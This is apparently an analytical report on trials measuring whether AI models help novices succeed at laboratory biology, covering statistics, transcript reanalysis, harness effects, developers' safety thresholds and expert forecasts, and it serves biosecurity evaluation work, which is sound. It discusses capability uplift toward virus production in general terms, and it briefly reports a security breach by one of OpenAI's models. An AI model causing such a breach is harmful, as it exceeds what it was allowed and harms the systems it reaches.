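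Participants sent the models 23 prompts a day on average. But 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped them find out what went wrong. Those who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. I would not read much into this by itself, since people who are stuck probably ask more questions.

Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between weeks two and eight, the people with AI became somewhat less confident that it was helping, while the internet-only group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

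### The pooled estimate of 1.4

Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues added an unplanned analysis. They fitted a Bayesian model, which starts from loose assumptions and updates them with the data, to all five tasks at once. The model gives each participant a skill level and treats AI's effects on the tasks as related, so results from the other tasks can help estimate the effect on a task with few successes.

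The model estimated an uplift ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind. Given the data and the assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). The probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%. For the three core tasks together, the estimated ratio was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

A ratio of 1.42 would raise the success rate from 12% to 17% on the virus task and from 55% to 78% on growing cells. It couldn't apply to the warm-up, where 78% of the internet-only group succeeded, so the ratio there can't exceed 1.29.

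The estimate is probably the best single summary of the trial, but it is weaker than a planned result because Hong and colleagues turned to it after seeing how few people had succeeded. Three other versions of the statistical model did give broadly similar pooled figures. The "typical task" is also an extrapolation from only five tasks. Hong and colleagues write that the interval excludes effects above 2.6, which holds for these AI models and these users if the statistical assumptions are right.

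### What a trial of this size could detect

Before the trial, Active Site used pilot runs to estimate how many people would succeed. The estimate for growing cells without AI was close, but the other two estimates were far too high.

| | Expected, internet only | Expected, with AI | Observed, internet only | Observed, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
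| Producing a virus | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Active Site needed about 75 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%, and it recruited that many. But only 6.6% of people succeeded without AI, and at that rate a trial of the same size is far less able to detect an effect. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that experts and experienced forecasters had also expected more successes.

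The sample-size formula from the first section shows how much less. With p₁ = 0.066 for the internet-only group and p₂ = 0.22 for the group with AI, it gives

n = 7.85 × (0.0615 + 0.1716) / 0.154² ≈ 77

which is the size of Active Site's groups. The smallest improvement that the trial would usually have detected was therefore from 6.6% to about 22%, a gain of 15 percentage points and a ratio of more than 3.

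For a doubling, from 6.6% to 13.2%, the formula gives

n = 7.85 × (0.0615 + 0.1143) / 0.0658² ≈ 319

or nearly 640 people in all, more than four times as many as took part. If the internet-only rate had been the 18.8% that Active Site expected, about 86 people per group would have been enough to detect a doubling.

The formula assumes a two-sided test, which checks for harm as well as benefit. Active Site tested only for benefit, which requires fewer people, but it used Fisher's exact test, which is stricter than the formula when successes are rare. For the smallest detectable rise, these two differences almost cancel out, and the answer is still about 22%. The number of people needed to detect a doubling falls to roughly 280 per group.

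Five people in the internet-only group succeeded, so the group with AI would have needed 13 successes for a significant result. Twelve would have given p = 0.064. If AI had doubled the success rate, the 77 people with AI would have produced about ten successes on average, so the trial would usually have failed to detect the effect. Hong and colleagues similarly calculated a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17%).

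The trial's results are still hard to reconcile with the jump of more than 20 percentage points that Active Site had planned for, but they are compatible with a doubling of the success rate. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9.9 points worse with AI to 6.9 points better, and a gain of 6.9 points would raise the success rate from 6.6% to 13.5%. Among 1,000 novices like these, a doubling would mean about 66 more who could complete the core tasks.

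Modest gains were hard to detect even on the easier tasks. A trial would need about 200 people per group to detect a rise from 55% to 69%, the difference in the cell-growing task.

In his post for METR, Righetti gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of what a future trial might find. That is about the smallest gain that a second trial of the same size would usually detect, if its internet-only group did as badly as the first trial's.

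### Which models the result describes

New models came out during the trial, and Active Site let participants use them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June 2025 | Trial starts with Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, the Gemini 2.5 series, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and the GPT-4 series |
| 7 August (day 28) | Participants get GPT-5 |
| 18 August (day 35) | Participants get Claude Opus 4.1 |
| 22 August (day 39) | Last session |
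| 18 February 2026 | Date of the paper |

The days in the table are laboratory sessions, since 7 August was six weeks after the start. GPT-5 was available for at most 12 of the 39 sessions and Opus 4.1 for five. By the time these models became available, many participants had been working on the core tasks for weeks. The result mostly reflects the models on sale in June 2025, with a small contribution of unknown size from the two August releases.

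The trial also doesn't show whether one model was much better than the others, because participants could switch freely between them. OpenAI's models generated 42% of the text, Gemini 33% and Claude 26%.

Four stronger models had appeared by the time the result was public, though accounts differ on when. Righetti counts four released while the trial was running, whereas Hindustan Times places four in the six months that Active Site took to publish. Either way, the finding was old when the paper came out. By then, o3 was ten months old, Opus 4 nine months and GPT-5 six, and Anthropic had already released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

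Active Site calls the result a "snapshot" of mid-2025, and the paper has "Mid-2025" in its title. Hong and colleagues also warn against using it to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. Torres told Hindustan Times that the newer models seemed less likely to invent plausible but wrong DNA sequences, one of the main complaints about the models in the trial.

The result is still used because there is little to replace it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cited the trial in September 2026 as its evidence on novices' laboratory work. Opus 4 was 16 months old by then, though the review did state that the models dated from mid-2025. The trial is not evidence against Anthropic's judgement, made the same month, that Mythos 5.1 had reached the CB-1 threshold, because none of the participants had used a model from 2026.

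### The Los Alamos pilot with o1

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes the pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which used a still older model, o1, from December 2024. Ten of the laboratory's employees, none with wet-lab experience, tried to get harmless bacteria to make a particular protein. Five had only the internet, and five also had ChatGPT with o1. The work took three days, and anyone who failed could try once more.

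| | Internet only | With o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The group with AI did better on every row of the table, but by only one person on the two most important rows. With five people per group, hardly any result could have been statistically significant. Even if all five people with o1 had made the protein, compared with two of the five without it, a one-sided Fisher's exact test would have given p = 0.08. The researchers acknowledge that the pilot was too small to test for uplift.

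Staff also helped participants who got stuck, for instance by suggesting how to word another prompt. This let the researchers watch everyone attempt as much of the work as possible, as they intended, but it makes the groups harder to compare and may explain why so many people in the internet-only group finished.

In the Los Alamos pilot, 60% of the internet-only group finished, so the uplift ratio couldn't have exceeded 1.7. The Los Alamos researchers recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI. Active Site's core tasks came close to that, but they had the opposite problem, because doubling the completion rate would have added only about five people to the number who finished.

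The pilot turned up a problem that Active Site's graders could not have seen in a sample. In early runs, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The researchers switched to o1 with its "deep research" mode, which seemed to solve this, but users then complained that its long answers slowed them down. o1 was a year old when the paper appeared, and a later model may well not share these faults, which are specific to particular products.

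### Whether anyone has repeated the trial with 2026 models

No wet-lab trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published by early December 2026. Hindustan Times reported in May that Active Site would publish a follow-up later in the year. In November, Rodriguez and colleagues still referred to what future studies with more advanced models "could find".

Active Site's job adverts suggest that more laboratory work has taken place, or is under way. *Synthetic Biology Associate* offered 16 weeks of part-time work, from 30 March to 17 July 2026, assembling genes independently with the help of AI. Active Site then advertised an eight-week term for the summer, with applications due by 1 June, and another for the autumn, with a deadline of 4 September. The autumn advert bars people from using their own devices at work and from taking other jobs or classes that would give them wet-lab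 experience. You would set the same rules for participants in a trial, although the advert does not call it one. In August, Built In Boston's *Active Site* page listed a job supporting "in-person uplift studies".

If the summer term was a trial and the analysis takes as long as it did in 2025, the results would appear around February 2027, when Claude Fable 5 would be about eight months old.

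## Checking the 2025 trial's transcripts against 2026 models

In the 153-novice trial, people with AI completed the core tasks no more often than people with only the internet. Some readers thought this confirmed how much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which a chatbot can't supply, while others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks to find out where people had gone wrong, and Rodriguez and colleagues published the results in November 2026. On one of the three core tasks, many failures that had looked like poor laboratory work had begun with a wrong decision at the computer.

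### Choosing the DNA pieces

In the DNA assembly task, participants had to work out which pieces of DNA fit together and how to join them before they could start the laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues chose this step because nobody who got it wrong could succeed afterwards, and because they expected a model with enough information to get it right. They could also check most participants' choices in the notebooks.

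Hong and colleagues judged people's choice of materials by what they requested. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and Hong and colleagues counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. But many had requested both right and wrong pieces, then used the wrong ones in the laboratory. Rodriguez's team therefore recorded which pieces each person used in their last attempt.

| Where people with AI ended up | Original coding | Recoded from notebooks |
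|---|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 | 17 |
| Wrong pieces | 4 | 27 |
| Right pieces, wrong method | not separated | 4 |
| Workable plan, failed in the laboratory | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

The recoding lowered the share of the group's failures that happened during the hands-on work from two-thirds to about a quarter. Some of the 17 people who never requested materials may have dropped out or missed too many sessions, since 13 people in the AI group attended fewer than 35 of the 39.

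The recoding also roughly doubles the success rate at the hands-on stage, from 21% (12 of 56 people) to 41% (12 of 29), because it leaves out everyone whose pieces or method could never have worked. With only 29 people, the 95% confidence interval around the 41% runs from roughly 25% to 60%.

Rodriguez and colleagues write that the hands-on success rate "could be as high as" 41%, but it may have been lower because they classified people by their last attempt. Participants could try as often as they liked, so someone who had the right pieces, made a mistake in the laboratory and then switched to the wrong pieces would count as having chosen wrongly. If five of the 31 people counted as choosing wrongly did this, the rate would be 12 out of 34, or 35%.

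These counts cover only the group with AI, which did slightly worse at assembling DNA than the internet-only group. Without the same count from the internet-only group's notebooks, it is unclear whether the models misled people or the choice is simply hard for novices. Hong and colleagues found that both groups requested the right materials at similar rates, but the recoding shows that requests are a poor guide to what people used.

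### Putting old questions to new models

Researchers can *replay* a trial's questions by giving a newer model the participants' 2025 messages from the transcripts and checking its answers against the known solution. The users' knowledge and wording stay the same, so a better answer must come from the model or its settings. This method suits choosing DNA pieces well, because that task has a right answer that doesn't depend on anyone's laboratory skill.

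Rodriguez and colleagues report that mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. A 2026 model recommended the right pieces and the right method where a mid-2025 model had got both wrong. The older models were also much worse at handling poorly worded questions.

The difference on poorly worded questions may matter more for novices than the corrected mistakes, because beginners often don't know what information a model needs. If someone asks which pieces to order but leaves out the list of pieces, one model might guess while another asks for the list. The second is more useful even if both would answer a complete question correctly, and a benchmark of carefully written questions wouldn't show the difference. If newer models make up for vague questions, people need less skill to use them.

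Replaying the 2025 transcripts with a newer model is only a partial substitute for a new trial, because participants wrote each message after the first in response to the 2025 model's answers. If the newer model answers the first message correctly, the rest of the old conversation no longer makes sense. A replay also cannot show whether the participant would have trusted the new answer and followed it.

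Picking questions that the old models got wrong can also exaggerate progress. Models often give different answers to the same question, so a 2025 model that failed once might succeed on a second try. A fair replay would ask the old model each question several more times, alongside the new one. The answers can also end up in newer models' training data, as happens with benchmarks, because the November post gives the correct pieces and method.

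Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, ran a similar but larger check without human participants. They repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By the end of that period, 44% of the findings had expired, meaning the effect had shrunk to a fifth of its original size or less, and another 34% had weakened. Most of the expired findings were about things models used to get wrong. In 2023, for example, 55% of the references ChatGPT gave in short literature reviews were fake, but recent models rarely invent them. Choosing the wrong DNA pieces is a similar kind of mistake, so it isn't surprising that newer models have mostly stopped making it.

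### If everyone had chosen correctly

If a better model had led all 60 people who requested materials to the right pieces and method, and 41% of them (12/29) had then succeeded in the laboratory, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. The success rate for the whole AI group would have been 32%, compared with 18% in the internet-only group. This difference would have been barely significant on a one-sided test like the one in the original analysis (p ≈ 0.04).

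But 25 is an upper estimate, because the 29 people who chose correctly were probably more able than the other 31. Many of them chose correctly despite unreliable advice, perhaps because they asked better questions, checked the answers more carefully or knew more biology. Any of these could also have helped them in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues found some evidence that general ability matters. In the internet-only group, people with higher non-verbal reasoning scores were more likely to succeed at growing cells (p = 0.020). The pattern in the AI group was similar but not statistically significant (p = 0.075).

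The result depends heavily on how well the other 31 people would have done with the right pieces and method:

| Assumed success rate of the other 31 | Total successes | Share of the 77 | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41%, the same as the 29 | 25 | 32% | 1.8 |
| 21%, half as high | 18 | 23% | 1.3 |
| 0% | 12 | 16% | 0.85 |

Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the people who chose wrongly would have failed in the laboratory anyway. The bottom row is too pessimistic, though, because at least one of the 31 would probably have succeeded.

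The number might be higher than 25, because participants who spent weeks on the wrong pieces had fewer chances to practise with the right ones. Correct advice at the start would have left more time to try again after a failure, and a newer model might also have helped people understand why an attempt had failed.

Even if 25 people with AI had assembled the DNA, the trial's main result would probably not have changed. Only four of the 12 who did assemble it also produced a virus. At the same rate, about eight of the 25 would have completed all three core tasks, fewer than the 13 needed for a significant difference. To change the result, a 2026 model would have to help with the other tasks too, and recoding the DNA task provides no evidence about whether it would.

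### Missing skill or weak models

The first explanation of the null result, missing hands-on skill, has some support from Active Site, which ran the trial. Its paper, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, attributes the low success rates in both groups to difficult tasks, a short timetable and participants' lack of laboratory experience. Hindustan Times also pointed out that people can't learn from a textbook alone how to tell why a delicate experiment has failed and how to fix the next one.

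Nine days before the reanalysis appeared, SecureBio researchers Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) published *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, which argues against relying on this barrier. They object that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a long procedure and recognise common problems takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real obstacle for novices, but argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. Mak also co-wrote the reanalysis, so it is not entirely independent of this argument.

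Jia and colleagues argue that basic skills are easy to acquire, citing the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter iGEM, an engineering biology competition, each year. Most of these students have teachers, unlike the trial's participants, so the trial is a better test of what people can learn alone. Its results partly support the argument. Most of the novices learned to measure small volumes and grow cells in eight weeks, but few managed the two harder core tasks.

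The reanalysis shows that some of the difficulty in assembling DNA had nothing to do with tacit knowledge. A person or a program can choose the right pieces from their sequences alone, without touching any equipment. Of the 48 people who requested materials and did not succeed, 31 had chosen the wrong pieces. This is strong evidence that the AI group's low success rate on this task was not mainly due to a lack of hands-on skill.

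But 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, so hands-on skill mattered too. It is harder to say how much a better model could make up for a lack of skill. Someone whose experiment failed might have made a clumsy mistake, or might have needed advice that a mid-2025 model couldn't give. The notebooks can show that a person had a workable plan, but not which of these happened.

Newer models still seem weak at deciding what to do next, which a struggling novice would need help with. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents real laboratory records from drug discovery and genomics, up to each of 20 decisions, and asked them to choose the next step. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about two in five of the marking criteria. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one, although their responses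 to one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge.

This is a small benchmark from the company Gamow Labs, and each agent tried each task only once. The marking follows what the laboratory decided, so a sensible alternative could lose marks. The decisions were also probably harder than most that a novice faces when repeating a standard procedure. Still, a model that reliably chooses the right DNA pieces may not be reliable when the experiment goes wrong.

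The evidence for the second explanation, that the models were weak, is therefore good for choosing the pieces but much thinner for the laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues found that AI could help novices a lot on a related task done entirely on a computer. On a test involving DNA fragments, people with AI averaged 0.778 and those without it averaged 0.167. Participants did not have to use the fragments in a laboratory.

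A new trial of the same task could separate the two explanations better than rereading the old transcripts. If 2026 models only removed the wrong choices, you would expect between 12 and about 25 successes among 77 similar novices, allowing for chance. A much higher number would suggest that the models had also helped with the laboratory work or with getting started.

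## The 2026 on-paper study and help that users failed to get

Novices in the laboratory trial gained little from the models of mid-2025, but novices in an on-paper trial did far better with nearly the same models than without AI. Zhang and colleagues, who work mainly at the data company Scale AI and at SecureBio, published the on-paper trial on 26 February 2026, eight days after the date on Active Site's paper. Their novices often did worse than the models did alone, so the models could already give more help than people were getting from them.

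### Participants, models and tasks

Ten of the trial's 57 participants had backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology. They answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. Most of them did one long task, either with AI or without it.

People with AI could switch between OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini (both from April 2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (from the same spring), the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several other models. Claude Opus 4 came out in May, halfway through data collection, and only 11% of participants used it. At publication, the finding was about as old as Active Site's.

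Zhang and colleagues took their tasks from eight sets:

| Task set | What it covers | Tasks | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Problems in virology experiments | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work with human pathogens | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory techniques | 40 | 1.5 hours |
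| LAB-Bench | Research skills | 28 | 1.5 hours |
| World Class Biology | Research questions in several parts | 20 | 6 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions from many fields | 18 | 4 hours |
| ABC-Bench | Biology tasks that need programming | 3 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | A design task in six parts | 1 | 13 hours |

About 15 people attempted each of the programming and long virology tasks, but only one or two attempted each of the other questions. Ten people produced all the results on six of the eight sets.

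### The ratio of 4.16

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This is an *odds ratio*, not the uplift ratio used for the other trials. Novices without AI were right about 5% of the time, so their odds (success over failure) were 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or a success rate of 18%. Zhang and colleagues put the rise at "approximately 5% to over 17%". The uplift ratio is therefore about 3.5 and the difference about 12 or 13 percentage points.

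That is still a large effect. Even the bottom of the interval would mean a rise from 5% to about 12%.

The group with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. It scored 41.3% on the pathogen test, compared with 10.4% for the group without AI, and 27.7% on the VCT, compared with 5.1%. The exception was the long virology task, where the group with AI scored 53.4% and the group without it scored 58.2%, a difference that was not significant. The researchers had given everyone the main published paper on the subject, which probably removed much of the searching that a model would have saved.

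Four of the sets had scores from experts who used the internet but no AI. Novices with AI scored higher than these experts on three, including the VCT (27.7% against 22.2%) and the pathogen test (41.3% against 31.0%), but lower on the molecular biology test (25.3% against 32.5%). However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90. The experts might have done better with more time, so I wouldn't conclude that novices with a chatbot know more virology than virologists.

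The result conflicts less with the laboratory trial than it appears to. In a written test, a participant can paste in the question and submit the model's answer, whereas the laboratory trial required participants to produce a dish of living cells.

### Models alone and people using them

Zhang and colleagues also had the models answer the questions without human help. On most question sets, the best model beat the novices who had access to it.

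| Task set | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model), 10.7% (average model) |

Participants would have scored about twice as high on the molecular biology test if they had copied the best model's answers. But they couldn't know in advance which model was best, and comparing them with a model chosen afterwards makes the models look too good. The average model is a fairer comparison, and on the pathogen test the novices only matched its score.

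Participants lost marks partly because they didn't know enough to judge when to believe a model. About 83% tried to check a model's output, and 52% expressed doubt about which model's answer was right. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Participants may also have asked for the wrong kind of help. They most often rated explanations of concepts as the most useful help, but the analysis of their notes suggested that correcting serious mistakes explained more of the gain.

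These percentages are rough. A language model assigned the labels, and some people were probably counted more than once, since the percentages fit counts out of 77 and the study had only 57 participants.

The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where the novices outscored the best model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended questions. The evidence for this is thin, because the set had only 18 questions and the novices led by the equivalent of about one. Some participants also found questions from this exam posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

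### How a negative result expires without a new model

On the molecular biology test, the novices scored 25.3% and the best model scored 49.2%, so the participants didn't get all the help that was already on sale. People in the laboratory trial also didn't make full use of AI, as 40% of those who had it never uploaded an image.

The one negative result against the experts could become wrong even with the same models. Novices with AI scored 25.3% on molecular biology and experts scored 32.5%, so a summary might say that AI does not bring novices up to expert level in this field. But the novices could overtake the experts by closing less than a third of the gap between their score and the best model's. They could do that by trusting the model more often, or a company could do it for them with a product that sends each question to the right model and checks the answer.

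### The same model with better tools

Researchers have measured how much a model's score changes when they change only its *harness* (or scaffolding), meaning the tools, instructions and software that let the model work through a task in steps.

*SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest biological example. It tested models on 146 problems in analysing data on where genes are active in tissue. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 38.4% with a basic harness, 48.1% with Anthropic's Claude Code, and 61.7% with a harness made by LatchBio, the company behind the benchmark. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 28.3% with the basic harness to 45.1% with Claude Code, which put it ahead of Opus 4.5 with the basic harness. LatchBio may have tailored its harness to its own test, but that doesn't explain the gains from Claude Code, which it didn't make.

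According to *BIABench* (2026), *BiomniBench*, a test of biomedical data analysis, similarly found that changing the harness affects scores more than moving to a new model generation does.

Other results are mixed. In *scBench-Long* (2026), a set of 21 long tasks on single-cell data, Opus 4.8 solved six tasks in at least two of three attempts with Claude Code, and three with another harness, PI. GPT-5.5 solved two with OpenAI's Codex and three with PI. *SciWorkBench* (2026) compared four models in Claude Code and in Codex and found that neither harness consistently helped. A better harness can therefore add a lot, but a given one may not.

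A model can also do better if it has longer to work. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, measured this in *tokens*, the short pieces of text that models read and write. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models much larger budgets than usual:

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
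|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Programming | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

An ordinary user would gain less than the table suggests. The models could submit many answers, and a run counted as a success if any was right. In half the runs, the software also told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it. Someone using a chatbot at home has no answer key and must pick the right answer out of several.

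None of the benchmarks tests laboratory biology. HealthBench is perhaps the closest to a novice asking for practical guidance, and scores on it hardly changed. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that extra computing helps most on tasks with many steps or with answers that can be checked objectively. Extra computing also costs money, so people with larger budgets benefit first.

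McFadyen and colleagues also found that the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving on FrontierMath at smaller budgets than the newer ones. Novices used both in the laboratory trial, so extra thinking time might do less to overturn findings about those two models than findings about their successors.

A newer model can improve an older one. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), researchers had models write harnesses for a weaker model. On one of the two platforms, harnesses written by stronger models raised the weaker model's score by 0.31, compared with 0.17 for harnesses it wrote itself.

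Users improve too. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), researchers gave some office-style workers an aid that made them plan their requests to an AI, then took it away. On the next task, those who had used the aid wrote better prompts, scoring 14.43 out of 39 against 11.07 for the others. Both scores are low, and more than a third of each group just copied out the task, so most participants still had much to learn.

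In these comparisons the researchers tried different setups at around the same time and did not retest a model months after its release. Their results show how far a score could move, but don't measure how far it has moved in practice.

### Margins in developers' safety policies

Developers can allow for later gains by requiring a model to score well below a concern threshold or by testing it again after a set time. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, counts 11 companies that have followed Anthropic in adopting a safety framework.

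Anthropic's older policies had the most definite numbers. The original, from September 2023, called for testing for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training resources) and every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical post about the 2024 revision, notes that the three-month interval became six months. It also objects that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed.

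The revised policy also had a margin. Anthropic would ask whether a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", which include better tools and prompting. It is hard to say which advances would count as surprising. In a reply to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an Anthropic employee conceded "significant under-elicitation" in the company's tests, but said the models were far enough below the thresholds that this did not matter.

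That defence stops working as models get close to a threshold. In the May 2025 novice trial, people using Opus 4 scored only seven points below Anthropic's lower threshold, and Claude Code alone raised Opus 4.5's score on LatchBio's problems by almost ten points. The two tests are very different, but the comparison supports Anthropic's decision not to rely on the seven-point margin.

The six-month interval may no longer apply. Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy with version 3.0 in February and made minor changes to it in April. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting it. A security breach by one of OpenAI's models and worries about another model's hacking ability prompted the rewrite, so the rules for biology may not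 change much.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded how well companies explain their allowance for later gains. One framework, which relies on a "safety buffer", got 25% on this criterion. Its developer says it "may" run early warning tests more often if progress suggests that the buffer is too small, but this does not specify a margin or a testing interval that an outsider could check.

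McFadyen and colleagues suggest that testers report performance at a range of computing budgets instead of just one. If a model's score is still rising at the largest budget, the testers haven't found its limit, and a developer would have good reason to leave a wider safety margin.

### When safeguards tighten after release

Developers can also make a public model less helpful than the one in a study. On the long virology task, two of the four models that Zhang and colleagues tested alone refused most or all requests. The researchers scored each refusal as zero, which lowered the average for models alone regardless of what those two models knew. A later version of the same model can also refuse more often, as SecureBio found with GPT-6.2 Astra.

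The study can't show how often refusals held its participants back, because the automated labels recorded model refusals for 25% of the group with AI and for 22% of the group without it, which had no model to use.

Suppose tighter filters made every available model refuse a random half of the study's questions, and people used the internet for those instead. By a rough calculation, the success rate with AI would drop from about 17% to 11%, and the uplift ratio from 3.4 to 2.2. A reader who relied on the published figure would then overestimate how much the public models help.

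The fall would be smaller if only one company tightened its filters, because participants could switch to another company's model. A company also can't add filters to copies of a model that users have already downloaded.

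## What forecasters predicted and what happened

Until someone runs a new trial, estimates of how much the latest models help people must rely partly on predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran two surveys on AI and biology whose answers can now be compared with results. In the first, most respondents expected it would take at least five years for a model to match a team of virologists on a written test, but a model did so within months. In the second, the median respondent expected about a quarter of the novices with AI to complete the core tasks in Active Site's laboratory trial, and one in twenty did.

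### When a model would match a team of virologists

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its first survey between December 2024 and February 2025, with 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports that the experts included heads of leading molecular biology laboratories and think tank researchers, and that 78% had doctorates. Respondents estimated when language models would gain each of 13 possible abilities and how each would change the risk of an epidemic.

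One of the 13 capabilities was beating the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most respondents thought this would not happen until after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already matched a top-performing team. The difference between matching and beating is minor compared with a forecast error of more than five years. The institute thought it likely that models had also reached a second capability on the list, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

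Respondents made these forecasts without knowing how well models were already doing. A model had overtaken the median virologist before the survey began, but SecureBio did not publish any scores until April 2025. Someone who had known this would probably have given an earlier date, so part of the error came from underestimating existing models.

### From a test score to the risk of an outbreak

The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% for 2028, and at 1.5% if a model matched the top team of virologists by early 2026. TIME reported this in July 2025 under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict".

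The headline goes further than the forecast. The experts gave the 1.5% figure when most of them thought such a model was years away. If one appeared by early 2026, they would have learned that AI in general was improving much faster than they had believed, and some of the extra risk may reflect that faster progress. They might give a different number after seeing the actual model. TIME reported that the institute planned to ask the same experts again.

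The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. Asked to suppose that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, they gave a median estimate of 1.25%, lower than the 1.5% for a good score on a written test. You would expect the opposite, because novices can already do the work in the influenza scenario. Medians from different questions don't have to be perfectly consistent, especially with 46 people, but the experts seem to have inferred a lot from the test score. Their influenza estimate fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaking and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

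*There is minimal quality data on expert concern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the survey's response rate. The institute invited about 1,500 experts and told them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work, and 46 (3%) finished. People who volunteer that much time may be more worried about AI than their colleagues, which would push the risk estimates up. This bias is less likely to explain the late dates, since worried people would presumably expect faster progress.

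### Predicting the laboratory trial

Active Site approached the institute in August 2025, as its trial was ending. Before anyone knew the results, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each trial group would complete all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | With AI | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
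| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.8 |

The differences and ratios in the first three rows compare the two medians, so they may not match what a typical person in each group had in mind.

The superforecasters' median forecasts came closest, followed by those of the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. The groups were small, and none of the differences the Forecasting Research Institute tested between them was statistically significant. When the institute repeatedly redrew its sample at random to see how much the order depended on chance, the order stayed the same more than 75% of the time.

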